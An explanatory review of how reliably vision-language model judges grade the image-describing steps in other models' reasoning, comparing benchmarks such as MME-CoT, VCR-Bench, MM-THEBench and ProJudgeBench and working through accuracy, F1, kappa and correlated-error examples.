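# How reliably vision-language models grade the visual steps in another model's reasoning

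## What it takes to grade a step that describes an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a question about a picture. Researchers grade the individual steps of these chains to compare models on benchmarks and to reward good reasoning during training. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another model, called the judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, is the judge they have studied most. Some steps are ordinary logic and arithmetic, but others state what the image shows, and a judge that checks those against the image can misread it too.

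An invented example shows the difference. A bar chart gives the number of visitors to a museum, in thousands, for April, May and June, and the bars stand at 30, 50 and 45. Somebody asks a model which month was the busiest and how many people came in all. The model reasons as follows:

1. The April bar stands at 30 and the June bar at 45.
2. The May bar stands at 40.
3. June was therefore the busiest month.
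4. The total is 30 + 40 + 45 = 125 thousand.

The first two lines are perception steps, which state something about the image, such as a count, a reading or a position. The last two are inference steps, which draw a conclusion from earlier statements without consulting the image. Step 2 is a misreading. Step 3 follows from the earlier steps but is false, because May was the busiest month. Step 4 contains an arithmetic error, since the three numbers add up to 115.

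A grader can find the addition error without the chart, but not the misreading, because 40 is as plausible a value for May as 50. The two errors cancel, so the stated total of 125 is correct. A grader who checked only the total would accept it, and a careful grader without the chart would change it to a wrong number.

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) also separates perception steps from inference steps, and uses "visual faithfulness" to mean whether a perception step is true of the image. Inference steps get no faithfulness label, so a grader doesn't have to decide whether step 3, a valid conclusion from a false premise, counts as an error, as they would if every step had to be labeled correct or incorrect.

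It is not always clear whether a step describes the image or draws an inference from it. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026), a study of how models misread charts, distinguishes direct misreadings from indirect ones. In a direct misreading, the model states the wrong value, such as 40 where the mark is at 50. In an indirect one, the wrong value never appears and only a later comparison implies it. If the museum chain had skipped step 2 and gone straight to "June was the busiest month", the misreading would still be there, inside a sentence that looks like an inference.

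### What the judge receives

A text-only judge receives the question and the reasoning but not the image. It can mark step 4 of the museum chain as wrong, but for step 2 it can only guess, based on what is plausible.

Many benchmarks give the judge reference notes, which are human-written or human-checked statements about the image and the solution. If the notes contain "May: 50", the judge can check step 2 by comparing two pieces of text, without reading the image. This works only if the notes cover the detail in question.

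A machine caption is a cheaper substitute, but the captioning model may leave out or misread the detail being graded. Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *MR. Judge* when they built training data for a judge. To produce examples of visual judgement, they had Qwen2.5-VL-32B describe each image in detail, and a text-only reasoning model then compared candidate responses using the description, without seeing the image. Because the descriptions sometimes lacked the detail needed for a decision, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint. They then used another model to remove traces of the hint and change phrases like "based on the description" to "as seen in the image".

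An image-aware judge receives the image itself. Uppaal and colleagues have their judge write a detailed description of the image before it labels any step, so that the labels depend more on what the image shows and less on what such images usually contain. The judge is still image-aware because the image remains in its input while it grades.

### Why a judge with the image still goes wrong

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong step and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. Three different faults can cause these errors, though one of them can cause only false acceptances.

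Sometimes the judge cannot make out a detail in the image. Pi and colleagues report a case where their trained judge compared two descriptions of a soccer game in a park. Both correctly mentioned six people, but the judge faulted them because it counted only five, missing a person partly hidden behind another. It still chose the better description because the other one also mentioned water bottles that were not in the picture. This counts as a success when whole responses are compared, but in step grading the judge would have wrongly rejected the statement "there are six individuals in the scene."

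Strong models still make errors of this kind on pictures that people find easy. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 short questions about images and kept only those that three annotators had all independently answered correctly. They tested eight models and counted a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, whereas a judge usually gets one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, solving 65.6% of the questions, but it solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model did better on those.

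However, these figures overstate the problem for ordinary images, because Su and colleagues also removed the questions that current models solved reliably. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that all six frontier models in its tests, including Astra, perform well on challenging recognition, counting and visual reading tasks. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) may be a more useful guide for charts. It measured accuracy on counting questions about scientific figures at 89.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76.1% for GPT-5.2. None of the other six models in that comparison exceeded 53.4% on any type of question. A judge checking counts in a figure might therefore get between one in nine and one in four wrong if it is one of the top two models, and far more if it is one of the other six. Newer models probably do better.

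A judge may also fail to use an image that it can read. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of a park bench and a question about the park's name. One answer is that the name is not visible. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. The judge prefers the second answer. Yet when the researchers ask the same model the question directly, it answers that the name cannot be determined from the image. The error arises because the judge favors the answer that offers more information and makes little use of the image, not because it cannot read the image.

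The remaining fault is that a judge can notice an error without lowering the score. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, inserted errors into good answers and asked judges for a score and a written justification. Some justifications named the error even though the score was the same as for the good answer. This happened mostly when the judge scored a single answer, and less when it compared two. The fault can only produce false acceptances. It is a little unclear how common it is. According to the paper's conclusion, judges "often" recognise errors without penalising them, but in the analysis, which covers only the Gemini-based judge, reading the justifications as well as the scores improved detection only marginally. Evidently, this judge's justifications also left out most of the errors it let through.

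A verdict alone does not show which of these faults produced it, or whether a correct verdict depends on the image at all. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two requirements. The verdict should stay the same when only the presentation changes, and it should change when an edit to the evidence makes a different verdict correct. For example, a judge that accepts "the May bar stands at 50" should reject the same sentence once the bar has moved to 40.

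### When the judge misreads what the author misread

A judge's average error rate measures how often it misreads images in general. How often it accepts a wrong step depends on how often it misreads the specific details that the other model got wrong, and those details are not a random sample.

Suppose a model reads 100 bars, one per step, and gets 10 wrong. A judge also misreads 10, and it passes a step if its own reading matches the model's and fails it otherwise. If the two sets of errors are independent, the model and the judge will both misread about one bar, so at most about one of the ten wrong steps passes. Now suppose some bars are hard to read, so that five of the judge's errors fall on bars the model also misread, and in three of those five cases both give the same wrong value. Three of the ten wrong steps now pass, although the judge's own error rate is still 10%. Even so, the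 share of correct verdicts over all 100 steps rises from 90 or 91% to 92%, because the judge now fails only five correct readings instead of nine.

Researchers have measured this kind of overlap mostly on text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give one third. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for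 the rest, that model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right when they matched its own.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. They estimate that even this correlation leaves the ten with about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

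The evidence for images is thinner and consists largely of single cases. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark on videos that present data, includes a chart of a company's quarterly sales with a question about which quarter of 2024 was highest. All five models that answered were wrong. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and InternVL3.5-38B, picked the fourth quarter, which had sales of 720 million against 754 million in the third. If any of these three had written "the fourth quarter was the highest" in a chain of reasoning, either of the other two would presumably have accepted it as judge. In a second case, four of the five models misinterpreted a line in the same way, although the chart's legend explains it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found only 11 images across three benchmarks on which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer.

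Models do not always make the same mistake. *Chartographer* (2026), which alters charts and repeats the question, asked how many bars exceed 0.25. On the original chart, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o all correctly answered two. On the altered chart the correct answer was three, but they answered four, five and one. If each had graded the others against its own count, it would have been right to mark them wrong, but for the wrong reason, because its own count was also wrong. Models may be more likely to make the same mistake when the image contains an obvious wrong answer, such as a second-tallest bar, but there are too few cases to tell.

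### Scoring the judge

Researchers measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with step labels, which are human verdicts on the same steps. To illustrate the common measures, suppose people have labelled 80 of 100 steps correct and 20 incorrect. Ten of the incorrect steps contain visual errors and ten contain logical errors. The judge rejects all ten steps with logical errors and two of those with visual errors, and it accepts the other 88 steps.

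Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, here 92%. Recall on incorrect steps is the share of wrong steps that the judge fails, 12 out of 20 or 60%. Precision is the share of failed steps that are wrong, here 100% because the judge failed no correct steps. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75 for the incorrect steps. The same calculation for the correct steps, with a precision of 80/88 and a recall of 1, gives 0.95. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, about 0.85, so it weights both classes equally even though there are more correct steps.

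Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. People pass 80% of the steps and the judge passes 88%. Two graders passing steps at random at those rates would agree on 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 72.8% of them. Kappa divides the actual agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it, which gives (0.92 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.71.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits ratings on a numerical scale, such as the proportion of a chain's perception steps that are faithful. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0.8 and 0.7 the same as one between 0.8 and 0.1. Uppaal and colleagues preferred the ICC because it accounts for the size of the difference. They use ICC(3,1), which for two raters equals twice the covariance of their scores divided by the sum of the two variances. A judge that rates every chain 0.1 higher than people do can still score a perfect 1.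 With passes coded as 1 and fails as 0, the example gives an ICC(3,1) of about 0.72.

The table compares this judge with one that passes every step without reading it. The last column shows the first judge on a different set, where all 20 errors are visual and the judge still catches one in five.

| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that passes everything | Same judge, all 20 errors visual |
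|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| Recall on incorrect steps | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| ICC(3,1) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.32 |

Accuracy is the least informative row, since a judge that flags no errors reaches 80%. The other measures show that judge's failure, but not the weakness of the first judge, which misses 80% of the visual errors and still has a kappa of 0.71. Uppaal and colleagues regard an ICC above 0.6 as acceptable, and the first judge's 0.72 would meet that threshold. However, they apply it to faithfulness ratings, which cover only perception steps, so a judge can't score well there by catching bad arithmetic. In the last column, the judge is no worse at any single task, yet kappa drops from 0.71 to 0.29 because the mix of errors is different. Scores from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless both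 report how many of the errors were visual. If the first judge had instead caught every visual error and only two of the logical ones, all five figures in its column would be the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate recall figure for visual errors, which is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second.

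## Judges that read human notes instead of looking at the image

When a benchmark supplies reference notes, the judge does not need to read the image. It can still make mistakes when comparing the notes with the response, and the notes can be incomplete or false.

In 2024, the benchmarks MathVerse and OlympicArena used GPT-4V, a predecessor of GPT-4o, to grade reasoning steps. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, criticize MathVerse and similar work for giving the judge only the final answer as a reference. They argue that such a judge checks whether a step is valid but not whether it helps solve the problem. They also note that many visual problems are too hard for the judge to solve, and they consider it unreasonable to have the judge grade solutions to those problems without knowing the correct one.

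Their own results support the second point. GPT-4o, which they use as the judge, answered only 40.6% of the test's reasoning questions correctly when it worked step by step. The argument is weaker for perception steps, because a model that cannot solve a geometry problem may still be able to read a length off the diagram. GPT-4o correctly answered 71.0% of the questions that mainly test recognition.

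### How MME-CoT turns images into text

MME-CoT has 1,130 questions, and the 837 that need several steps of reasoning come with notes. Given the question and the correct answer, GPT-4o first drafted a solution and a description of the image. Human annotators then used the draft to write down the key steps, those needed to reach the answer. They worked out a solution themselves if the draft was no good, and listed the steps of each solution if a problem had several.

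This produced 3,865 key steps, of which 2,667 are conclusions and 1,198 are captions (statements about the image). The annotators also checked and corrected 1,579 reference captions. Each question has an average of 3.2 key conclusions, 1.4 key captions and 1.9 reference captions.

GPT-4o uses these notes to calculate two scores for each response:

- Recall = key steps that appear in the response / all key steps
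- Precision = correct steps in the response / all steps in the response that describe the image or draw a conclusion

For recall, GPT-4o looks for each key step in the response and counts it only if all the details match, including any numbers. If the problem has several solutions, the score uses the one that fits the response best. For precision, GPT-4o splits the response into steps and sorts them into image observations, logical inferences and background information. Background steps, such as "yogurt is a good source of protein", do not count. An observation or inference is correct if it matches the notes or if GPT-4o finds it reasonable given the notes. The final quality score is the F1 of precision and recall.

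In one published example, the question is which of two dishes in a photograph is healthier. The notes contain four key steps: the first dish looks like a fruit and nut salad, the second looks like grilled or roasted chicken, the first is healthier, and the answer is A. QVQ-72B describes the first dish as yogurt with fruit and granola and the second as a plate of roasted potatoes, and it answers A. GPT-4o finds three of the four key steps in this response, for a recall of 3/4, and passes all five steps that count toward precision, for a precision of 5/5. The F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.86.

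If the annotators are right about the chicken, the judge was wrong to accept the potato step. The notes didn't cause this error, because they mention the chicken, and Jiang and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to check that the key elements of an observation match. When it scored recall, the key step it failed to find was presumably the chicken. In that case, it detected the mismatch in one task and missed it in the other. If it had rejected the potato step, precision would have been 4/5 and the F1 0.77.

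A smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, described the same dish as fried food, "possibly pancakes or waffles". Its recall was also 3/4, but its precision was 5/6 and its F1 was 0.79. Both models misidentified the chicken and still answered correctly, but the other model's F1 was 0.07 higher, apparently because GPT-4o accepted the potatoes but not the pancakes.

GPT-4o can process images, but the prompts that Jiang and colleagues published have slots only for text: the question, the correct answer, the response and the notes. The judge therefore appears to grade with an answer key but without seeing the image. Its errors matter beyond the original paper because other researchers can easily run their own models on the benchmark. Two widely used evaluation toolkits have supported it since March 2025, according to the project's code repository (MME-Benchmarks, *MME-CoT*, 2025).

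### The same method on video and with a language model as judge

*VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to video, drawing on MME-CoT and on LlamaV-o1, which introduced VRC-Bench and grades reasoning about images along several dimensions. VCR-Bench has 1,034 questions about 859 videos. Gemini 2.0 drafted the notes and people checked them, which left 4,078 reference steps. Of these, 2,789 describe what the video shows, about 2.7 per question. GPT-4o again splits each response into steps and compares them with the notes.

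A judge that reads only text can catch a visual error when the human notes cover the right detail. One VCR-Bench question is how many anchors appear in a news report, and the answer is two: a man at the start and a woman about two minutes in. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also answered two, but it missed the woman and counted a man in a warehouse instead. According to the notes, nobody shown between the two anchors is an anchor, so the judge can reject the claim about the man in the warehouse. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites four works, including VERIFY, a 2025 benchmark of visual explanation and reasoning, for the observation that models can reach correct answers through obviously faulty reasoning.

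Huang and colleagues chose their judge, Qwen3-32B, for its skill with text alone. This 2025 language model grades responses without any visual input. They picked it partly because a university lab can run it on its own computers, which makes the results cheap to reproduce. The benchmark has 1,340 questions about images and videos, with an average of 4.2 reference steps per question, about half of which involve perception. Qwen3-32B receives one reference step at a time, along with all the steps of the response, and decides whether any response step matches it fully or partly, or whether none does.

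### Statements the notes leave out

Two or three statements about an image cover very little of what a model might mention. One MME-CoT question is about how many puppies in two photographs are sticking out their tongues. According to the notes, each photograph has one puppy, and its tongue is not out. GPT-4o's response also mentions an orange blanket in the first photograph and a purple background in the second. A text-only judge can't confirm either color from the notes, and it couldn't have detected the error if the response had called the blanket green.

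The three benchmarks handle such steps differently. In MME-CoT, a step that is not in the notes still counts as correct if it is logically valid, doesn't contradict the notes and isn't evidence against the correct answer. The green blanket meets all three conditions. GPT-4o might reject an observation that seems implausible, but a green blanket is as plausible as an orange one. VCR-Bench leaves a step out of the precision score if it can't be verified from the notes. In MM-THEBench, precision is the share of a response's steps that match a reference step, so any observation without a match lowers it, even if the observation is true.

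Suppose a response contains ten steps that describe the image or draw conclusions. Four match the notes, one contradicts them, and five concern details the notes do not cover.

| | MME-CoT | VCR-Bench | MM-THEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
| Model that drafted the notes | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| Statements about the image or video per question | 1.4 key captions, 1.9 reference captions | 2.7 | 2.1 |
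| Step that the notes do not cover | passes if it conflicts with nothing | does not count | counts as unmatched |
| Precision in the example | 9/10 = 90% | 4/5 = 80% | 4/10 = 40% |

None of the three percentages depends on whether the five uncovered steps are true. The response would score 90% under MME-CoT even if all five were false, and 40% under MM-THEBench even if all five were true.

This affects how to interpret the published scores. In MM-THEBench, GPT-5 has a precision of 39.6% on images, and no model exceeds 40%. Huang and colleagues attribute low precision mainly to redundant or irrelevant steps, which is a fair reading of what they measure. The score therefore does not show that 60% of GPT-5's steps are wrong.

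VCR-Bench has the opposite problem, because a model can get high precision by describing very little. InternVideo2.5-8B reaches 98.4% precision on perception steps, while OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, gets 70.0%. But InternVideo2.5-8B states only 6.9% of the required observations, compared with 52.4% for o1. Qi and colleagues explain that weaker models often write only one or two steps. The F1 scores, 12.9 for InternVideo2.5-8B and 59.9 for o1, rank the two more sensibly, but because F1 also counts completeness, it does not show how many of a model's statements are true.

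Gaps in the notes don't affect recall, since it only covers statements that are in them. However, a false statement lowers recall only if it replaces a required one. A response that correctly identifies the chicken and then invents a side dish has the same recall as one that mentions only the chicken. Checking whether a model's perception steps are true therefore requires precision, which gaps in the notes do affect.

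Splitting the response into steps can hide further errors. Jiang and colleagues ask GPT-4o for steps with one conclusion each, but in the example of the two dishes, QVQ-72B's first observation remained one step and received one verdict, although it mentions yogurt, bananas, strawberries, blueberries, granola, iced tea, coffee and potatoes. The notes for that dish mention only fruit and nuts. GPT-4o also returns at most 40 steps per response, so it has to merge or omit parts of a very long chain of reasoning.

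MM-THEBench's second grading method uses specific questions about each response, such as whether the model correctly identified a fitted line in a chart as horizontal. If the answer is no, Qwen3-32B also decides whether the failure is a hallucination, meaning a claim that conflicts with the image, the facts or the logic of the problem. Specific questions make the verdicts easier to interpret, but an invented detail that no question covers will usually go uncounted. On images, all 14 models score between 90 and 96 out of 100 for freedom from hallucination, perhaps partly because the questions cover so little.

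One broader question could catch such details. For every response, Qwen3-32B must say whether the reasoning uses the image or video "consistently and accurately". It can check consistency, but it can check accuracy only against the notes. This question is worth 6 points, while the specific perception questions are together worth 9.35 on average, so it accounts for roughly two fifths of the perception score.

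### Errors in the notes

A model drafted the initial notes for all three benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer because this led to more accurate solutions, but it could also lead the model to describe the image to fit the answer. The annotators then had to notice any misreading of the image in text that already sounded right.

If the people checking the notes missed an error, the judge would grade against it. Suppose the notes for the museum chart had "May: 40". A text-only judge would accept a step that read the bar as 40 and reject a response that correctly read it as 50. This would favor models that misread the chart in the same way as the model that drafted the notes. Errors shared between models, which are a risk when the judge looks at the image, can therefore also affect grading through the notes.

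Huang and colleagues report that people spent about 120 hours reviewing the draft steps, or a little over five minutes per question. The researchers then inspected 10% of each annotator's work. If less than 10% of the sample was faulty, they corrected those cases and accepted the rest. If 10 to 30% was faulty, the annotator had to revise everything, and above 30% the researchers discarded all of that annotator's work. They then did a final inspection of another 10%, in which the share of faulty cases had to be below 30%. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the specific grading questions after the human review, and the same 30% limit applied to them.

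The 30% limit is a maximum, so the actual error rate could be anywhere below it. A faulty annotation also isn't necessarily false, because any departure from the guidelines counts, such as including an unnecessary step. Still, 30% is a generous limit for an answer key.

The model that drafted the notes may also have an advantage when it is tested. In MM-THEBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same accuracy on images (67.3% and 67.9%) and almost the same precision (39.9% and 39.6%). But Gemini-2.5-Pro's recall is 70.2%, while GPT-5's is 59.2%, most likely because Gemini-2.5-Pro tends to write down the same steps it chose when it drafted the notes. Shared misreadings could also contribute, but the scores don't separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues advise against treating Gemini-2.5-Pro's results as evidence of better reasoning.

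The other benchmarks show less of this. GPT-4o has the best recall of the models tested on the full MME-CoT, at 51.2%, even though QVQ-72B and Virgo-72B answer slightly more reasoning questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these two models sometimes skip steps. GPT-4o may also have higher recall because it helped draft the notes, but it leads QVQ-72B by only 0.7 points. In VCR-Bench, Gemini-2.0-Flash ranks second to o1 in both reasoning quality and accuracy, so there is no sign that it benefited from notes drafted by Gemini 2.0.

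### How well people have checked the judges

The February 2025 version of the MME-CoT paper does not compare GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones. The potato example suggests that such a comparison would have been worthwhile, although a single case cannot show how often the judge makes this kind of mistake.

Qi and colleagues defend their evaluation by reporting that, across the models they tested, the reasoning-quality score correlates with final-answer accuracy at r = 0.89. This is good evidence that the score tracks something about a model's ability, but weak evidence that individual verdicts are right, because better models will both answer more questions correctly and mention more of the required steps. The correlation would remain high even if GPT-4o overlooked many false observations in every model's responses.

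Only Huang and colleagues report checking their judge directly against humans. Experts graded 300 randomly chosen cases by the same procedure as the judge, Qwen3-32B. Their scores for final-answer accuracy differed from the model's by less than one percentage point. The results for steps and specific questions are the most relevant to perception steps, but the researchers give no figures for them and say only that the differences stayed "within a small and consistent range".

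Even a small difference there would leave two questions open. The judge and the experts could produce similar overall scores while disagreeing on individual steps. If the judge wrongly passes ten steps and wrongly fails ten others, its precision score is the same as a perfect grader's. And if the experts relied on the notes, as the shared procedure suggests, they had no better way than Qwen3-32B to check a detail that the notes omit. The comparison would then show how well the judge compares texts, not how well it identifies false statements about the image.

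Huang and colleagues acknowledge that grading without the image may make the verdicts less faithful to what it shows. They suggest a future panel in which a language model grades the reasoning and two vision-language models grade the perception. A newer language model than Qwen3-32B would probably make fewer matching errors like the one with the potatoes, but it still could not determine the color of the blanket without the image.

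### Checking whether the answer follows from the reasoning

Some questions about a chain of reasoning do not depend on the image. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B to check whether a model's final answer agrees with the conclusion of its reasoning. They studied vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and tried to mislead them with false captions or a false beginning to their reasoning. Some models then gave the correct final answer even though their reasoning supported a different option.

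Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer, which is different from visual faithfulness. In the museum example, the busiest month was May. If the chain concludes that it was June and the model answers "June", the response is consistent but wrong. If the model answers "May" after the same chain, the response is inconsistent but right. The judge can check consistency from the text alone, without notes, because it doesn't need to know which month was busiest.

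The evidence for the judge is also better here, though it does not include a measured rate of agreement with people. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found Qwen3-32B reliable, and they looked through a sample of its verdicts themselves. They also repeated the check with GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. All three judges gave the same verdict in 92.3% of cases on 3DSRBench and 94.2% on CVBench, two benchmarks that test spatial reasoning. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.85 on 3DSRBench and 0.88 on CVBench.

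Language models can agree because they make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. To share a mistake in this task, all three judges would have to misread a conclusion in front of them, which seems less likely than sharing a gap in knowledge. The same level of agreement would be much less reassuring for perception steps. Given the notes on the two puppies, all three judges might well accept the green blanket.

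## Judges scored against human labels for every step

Human labels for each step can reveal mistakes that several judges share, if the annotators looked at the image. Two benchmarks from March 2025, ProJudgeBench and VisualProcessBench, provide such labels for tens of thousands of steps.

### ProJudgeBench

For *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 400 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, from primary school to olympiad level. Some include one or more images, and the rest are text only. Ten models, including GPT-4o, together wrote five solutions per problem. With 400 reference solutions, whose steps all count as correct, the dataset has 2,400 solutions and 50,118 steps.

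Six annotators with at least undergraduate-level knowledge of the subject labeled the steps, using the reference solutions as a guide. For each wrong step, they wrote down the cause and chose one of seven error types: reasoning, visual interpretation, numerical calculation, symbolic calculation, knowledge, question understanding, or no solution provided. A visual interpretation error is a misreading of a figure, such as a wrong coordinate, shape or spatial relationship. The team had some solutions annotated twice and redid those with large discrepancies, but the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed.

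The judge's prompt includes the correct final answer as a hint. The judge has to solve the problem first, then mark each step as right or wrong and name the type of any error. The hint helps a lot because the judge can detect that a solution with a different final answer contains an error, even if it can't read the figure. It still has to find the step where the error occurred.

The table shows the share of steps that each judge marked correctly, and its accuracy on three of the error types.

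| Judge | Step correctness | Reasoning errors | Numerical errors | Visual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.10% | 52.94% | 40.90% | 9.61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.51% | 40.70% | 30.18% | 26.60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 72.61% | 40.06% | 32.44% | 27.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.93% | 40.11% | 39.91% | 1.49% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 78.85% | 17.95% | 27.08% | 3.31% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 25.58% | 8.19% | 8.18% | 0% |
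| InternVL2.5-8B, fine-tuned | 84.50% | 53.97% | 22.14% | 30.98% |

### How good is 85%?

The paper's statistics seem to conflict on how many steps are wrong. The paper reports that 21.6% of steps are wrong, but it also gives an average of 6.6 wrong steps in solutions that average 20.8 steps, which would be 31.7%. A judge that passes every step would be right 78% of the time at the first error rate and 68% at the second.

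One can work out which is right from the published scores. A judge's score on visual errors is a whole number of steps divided by the total number of visual errors. The paper lists nine different non-zero scores for this type, and 936 is the smallest total that can produce all nine when scores are truncated to two decimals. The totals for the smaller error types can be found the same way. The paper also reports each judge's accuracy over all error types combined, so one can then solve for the total number of wrong steps, which is about 10,860, or 21.7% of all steps. The average of 6.6 therefore probably covers only the solutions that contain an error, which would number about 1,650.

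Marking every step correct would give an accuracy of about 78%. GPT-4o scores seven points higher than that, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B and both Gemini models score lower. These three are still useful for finding errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, found and correctly named 36% of them. But its low accuracy means it must also have misjudged at least 17% of the correct steps.

A judge's score on step correctness barely measures how well it catches visual errors. The 936 visual errors make up less than 2% of all steps, so a judge could miss all of them and still score 98%.

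### What GPT-4o's 9.61% on visual errors means

GPT-4o's score corresponds to 90 of the 936 visual errors. The other 846 may include errors that it noticed but misclassified. For example, if a solution gives the side of a triangle as 5 and the figure shows 4, GPT-4o might mark the step as wrong but call it a reasoning error. Neither the main text nor the appendix, which contains the judge's prompt and the definitions of the error types, specifies whether that counts as a miss. It probably does, because Ai and colleagues call the measure classification accuracy.

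In that case, GPT-4o caught at least 9.61% of the visual errors and possibly far more. Its step correctness doesn't narrow this down, because the roughly 7,470 steps it misjudged could include all of the remaining 846 visual errors or none of them.

Some results suggest that part of the problem is how the models label errors. GPT-4o scores highest on question understanding errors, at 30.10%, against 8.06% and 9.13% for the Gemini models. That type includes misapplying a problem's conditions, which often appear in figures, so GPT-4o may have labeled some misread figures this way. Qwen2.5-VL-72B identifies 40% of reasoning errors but only 1.49% of visual ones, possibly because it rarely uses the visual category.

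The same caution applies to the Gemini models' scores. A judge that called every step a visual error would score 100% on visual errors, and the paper doesn't report how often judges apply that label wrongly. The Gemini models may read figures better than GPT-4o, or they may just label steps as visual errors more readily.

Ai and colleagues want judges to diagnose what a model is bad at, and for that purpose the 9.61% can be taken at face value. Anyone who used GPT-4o to count a model's visual errors would miss about nine in ten of them, whether GPT-4o marked those steps correct or put them in the wrong category.

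### Errors made and errors caught

In ProJudgeBench, models both write solutions and grade them, so Ai and colleagues could compare the errors a model makes with the errors it recognizes. They did this for two models and left out reasoning errors, by far the most common type. Both models often misread figures and rarely recognized visual errors in the solutions they graded. They also made many calculation errors but were fairly good at recognizing them when grading. They made fewer knowledge errors and were poor at recognizing them.

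Ai and colleagues suggest that models could reduce their calculation errors by checking their own work. This makes sense, since a model that gets an addition wrong can often get it right the second time. Looking at a figure again helps less if the model can't make out the detail.

However, the comparison uses the same classification scores, so the models may have detected some of the visual errors they seem to have missed, but misclassified them. It also compares only totals for each type of error. The figures a model misreads in its own reasoning might not be the ones where it misses errors when judging, so the comparison doesn't show that a model accepts its own misreadings.

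InternVL models judged solutions by their own family more accurately than solutions by other models, although shared misreadings should make them less accurate on those solutions. But this accuracy covers all steps, so it would barely change even if the judges accepted every misreading in their family's solutions.

A missed visual error can also affect many of the later steps in a solution. In ProJudgeBench, the first visual error tends to come within the first few steps, while reasoning errors become more frequent later.

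### Judges trained on GPT-4o's labels

Ai and colleagues also trained three small models as judges, and two of them identified over three times as many visual errors as GPT-4o. After training, InternVL2.5-8B identified 290 of the 936 visual errors (30.98%), up from 0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 31.62%.

This is surprising because GPT-4o labeled their training data. About 85% of the 173,354 training examples are solutions that other models wrote and GPT-4o graded step by step. For the rest, GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions and recorded each error's type.

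One possible reason the students outperformed the teacher is that inserted errors have more reliable labels, since GPT-4o didn't need to detect a mistake it had just made. The researchers also removed examples with little variety in their errors, which may have left a larger share of visual errors. Both would teach a model to use the visual category more often, which could raise its score without making it better at reading figures. The fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B's step correctness is 84.50%, almost the same as GPT-4o's, so it didn't raise its score by rejecting steps indiscriminately.

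The size of the improvement is partly misleading, because some of it probably came from learning the output format. Before training, InternVL2.5-8B marked only 25.58% of the steps correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B marked only 11.47%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could have scored 78% by passing every step and 22% by failing every step, so its lower score suggests that much of its output was unusable. The prompt requires a list that repeats the full text of every step, and small models may well fail to produce one for a solution with dozens of steps.

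### VisualProcessBench

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, took their questions from five existing benchmarks of reasoning about images, most of them mathematical. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QvQ-72B and InternVL2.5-78B wrote the 2,866 solutions, which have 26,950 steps in total. Thirteen annotators with university degrees labeled the steps in three days, about 690 per person per day. They could see the image, the question and the correct answer. They labeled 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral. A neutral step contains no reasoning or adds no information, such as an opening sentence that announces the task.

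The researchers reviewed about a tenth of each batch and sent back batches in which they found errors, but some mistakes evidently remained. In one published example, the task is to find the range of the numbers in a table. The annotators marked every step after the introduction as incorrect, including the statement that the range is the maximum minus the minimum, which is true whatever the table contains. A judge that accepts this definition therefore loses points.

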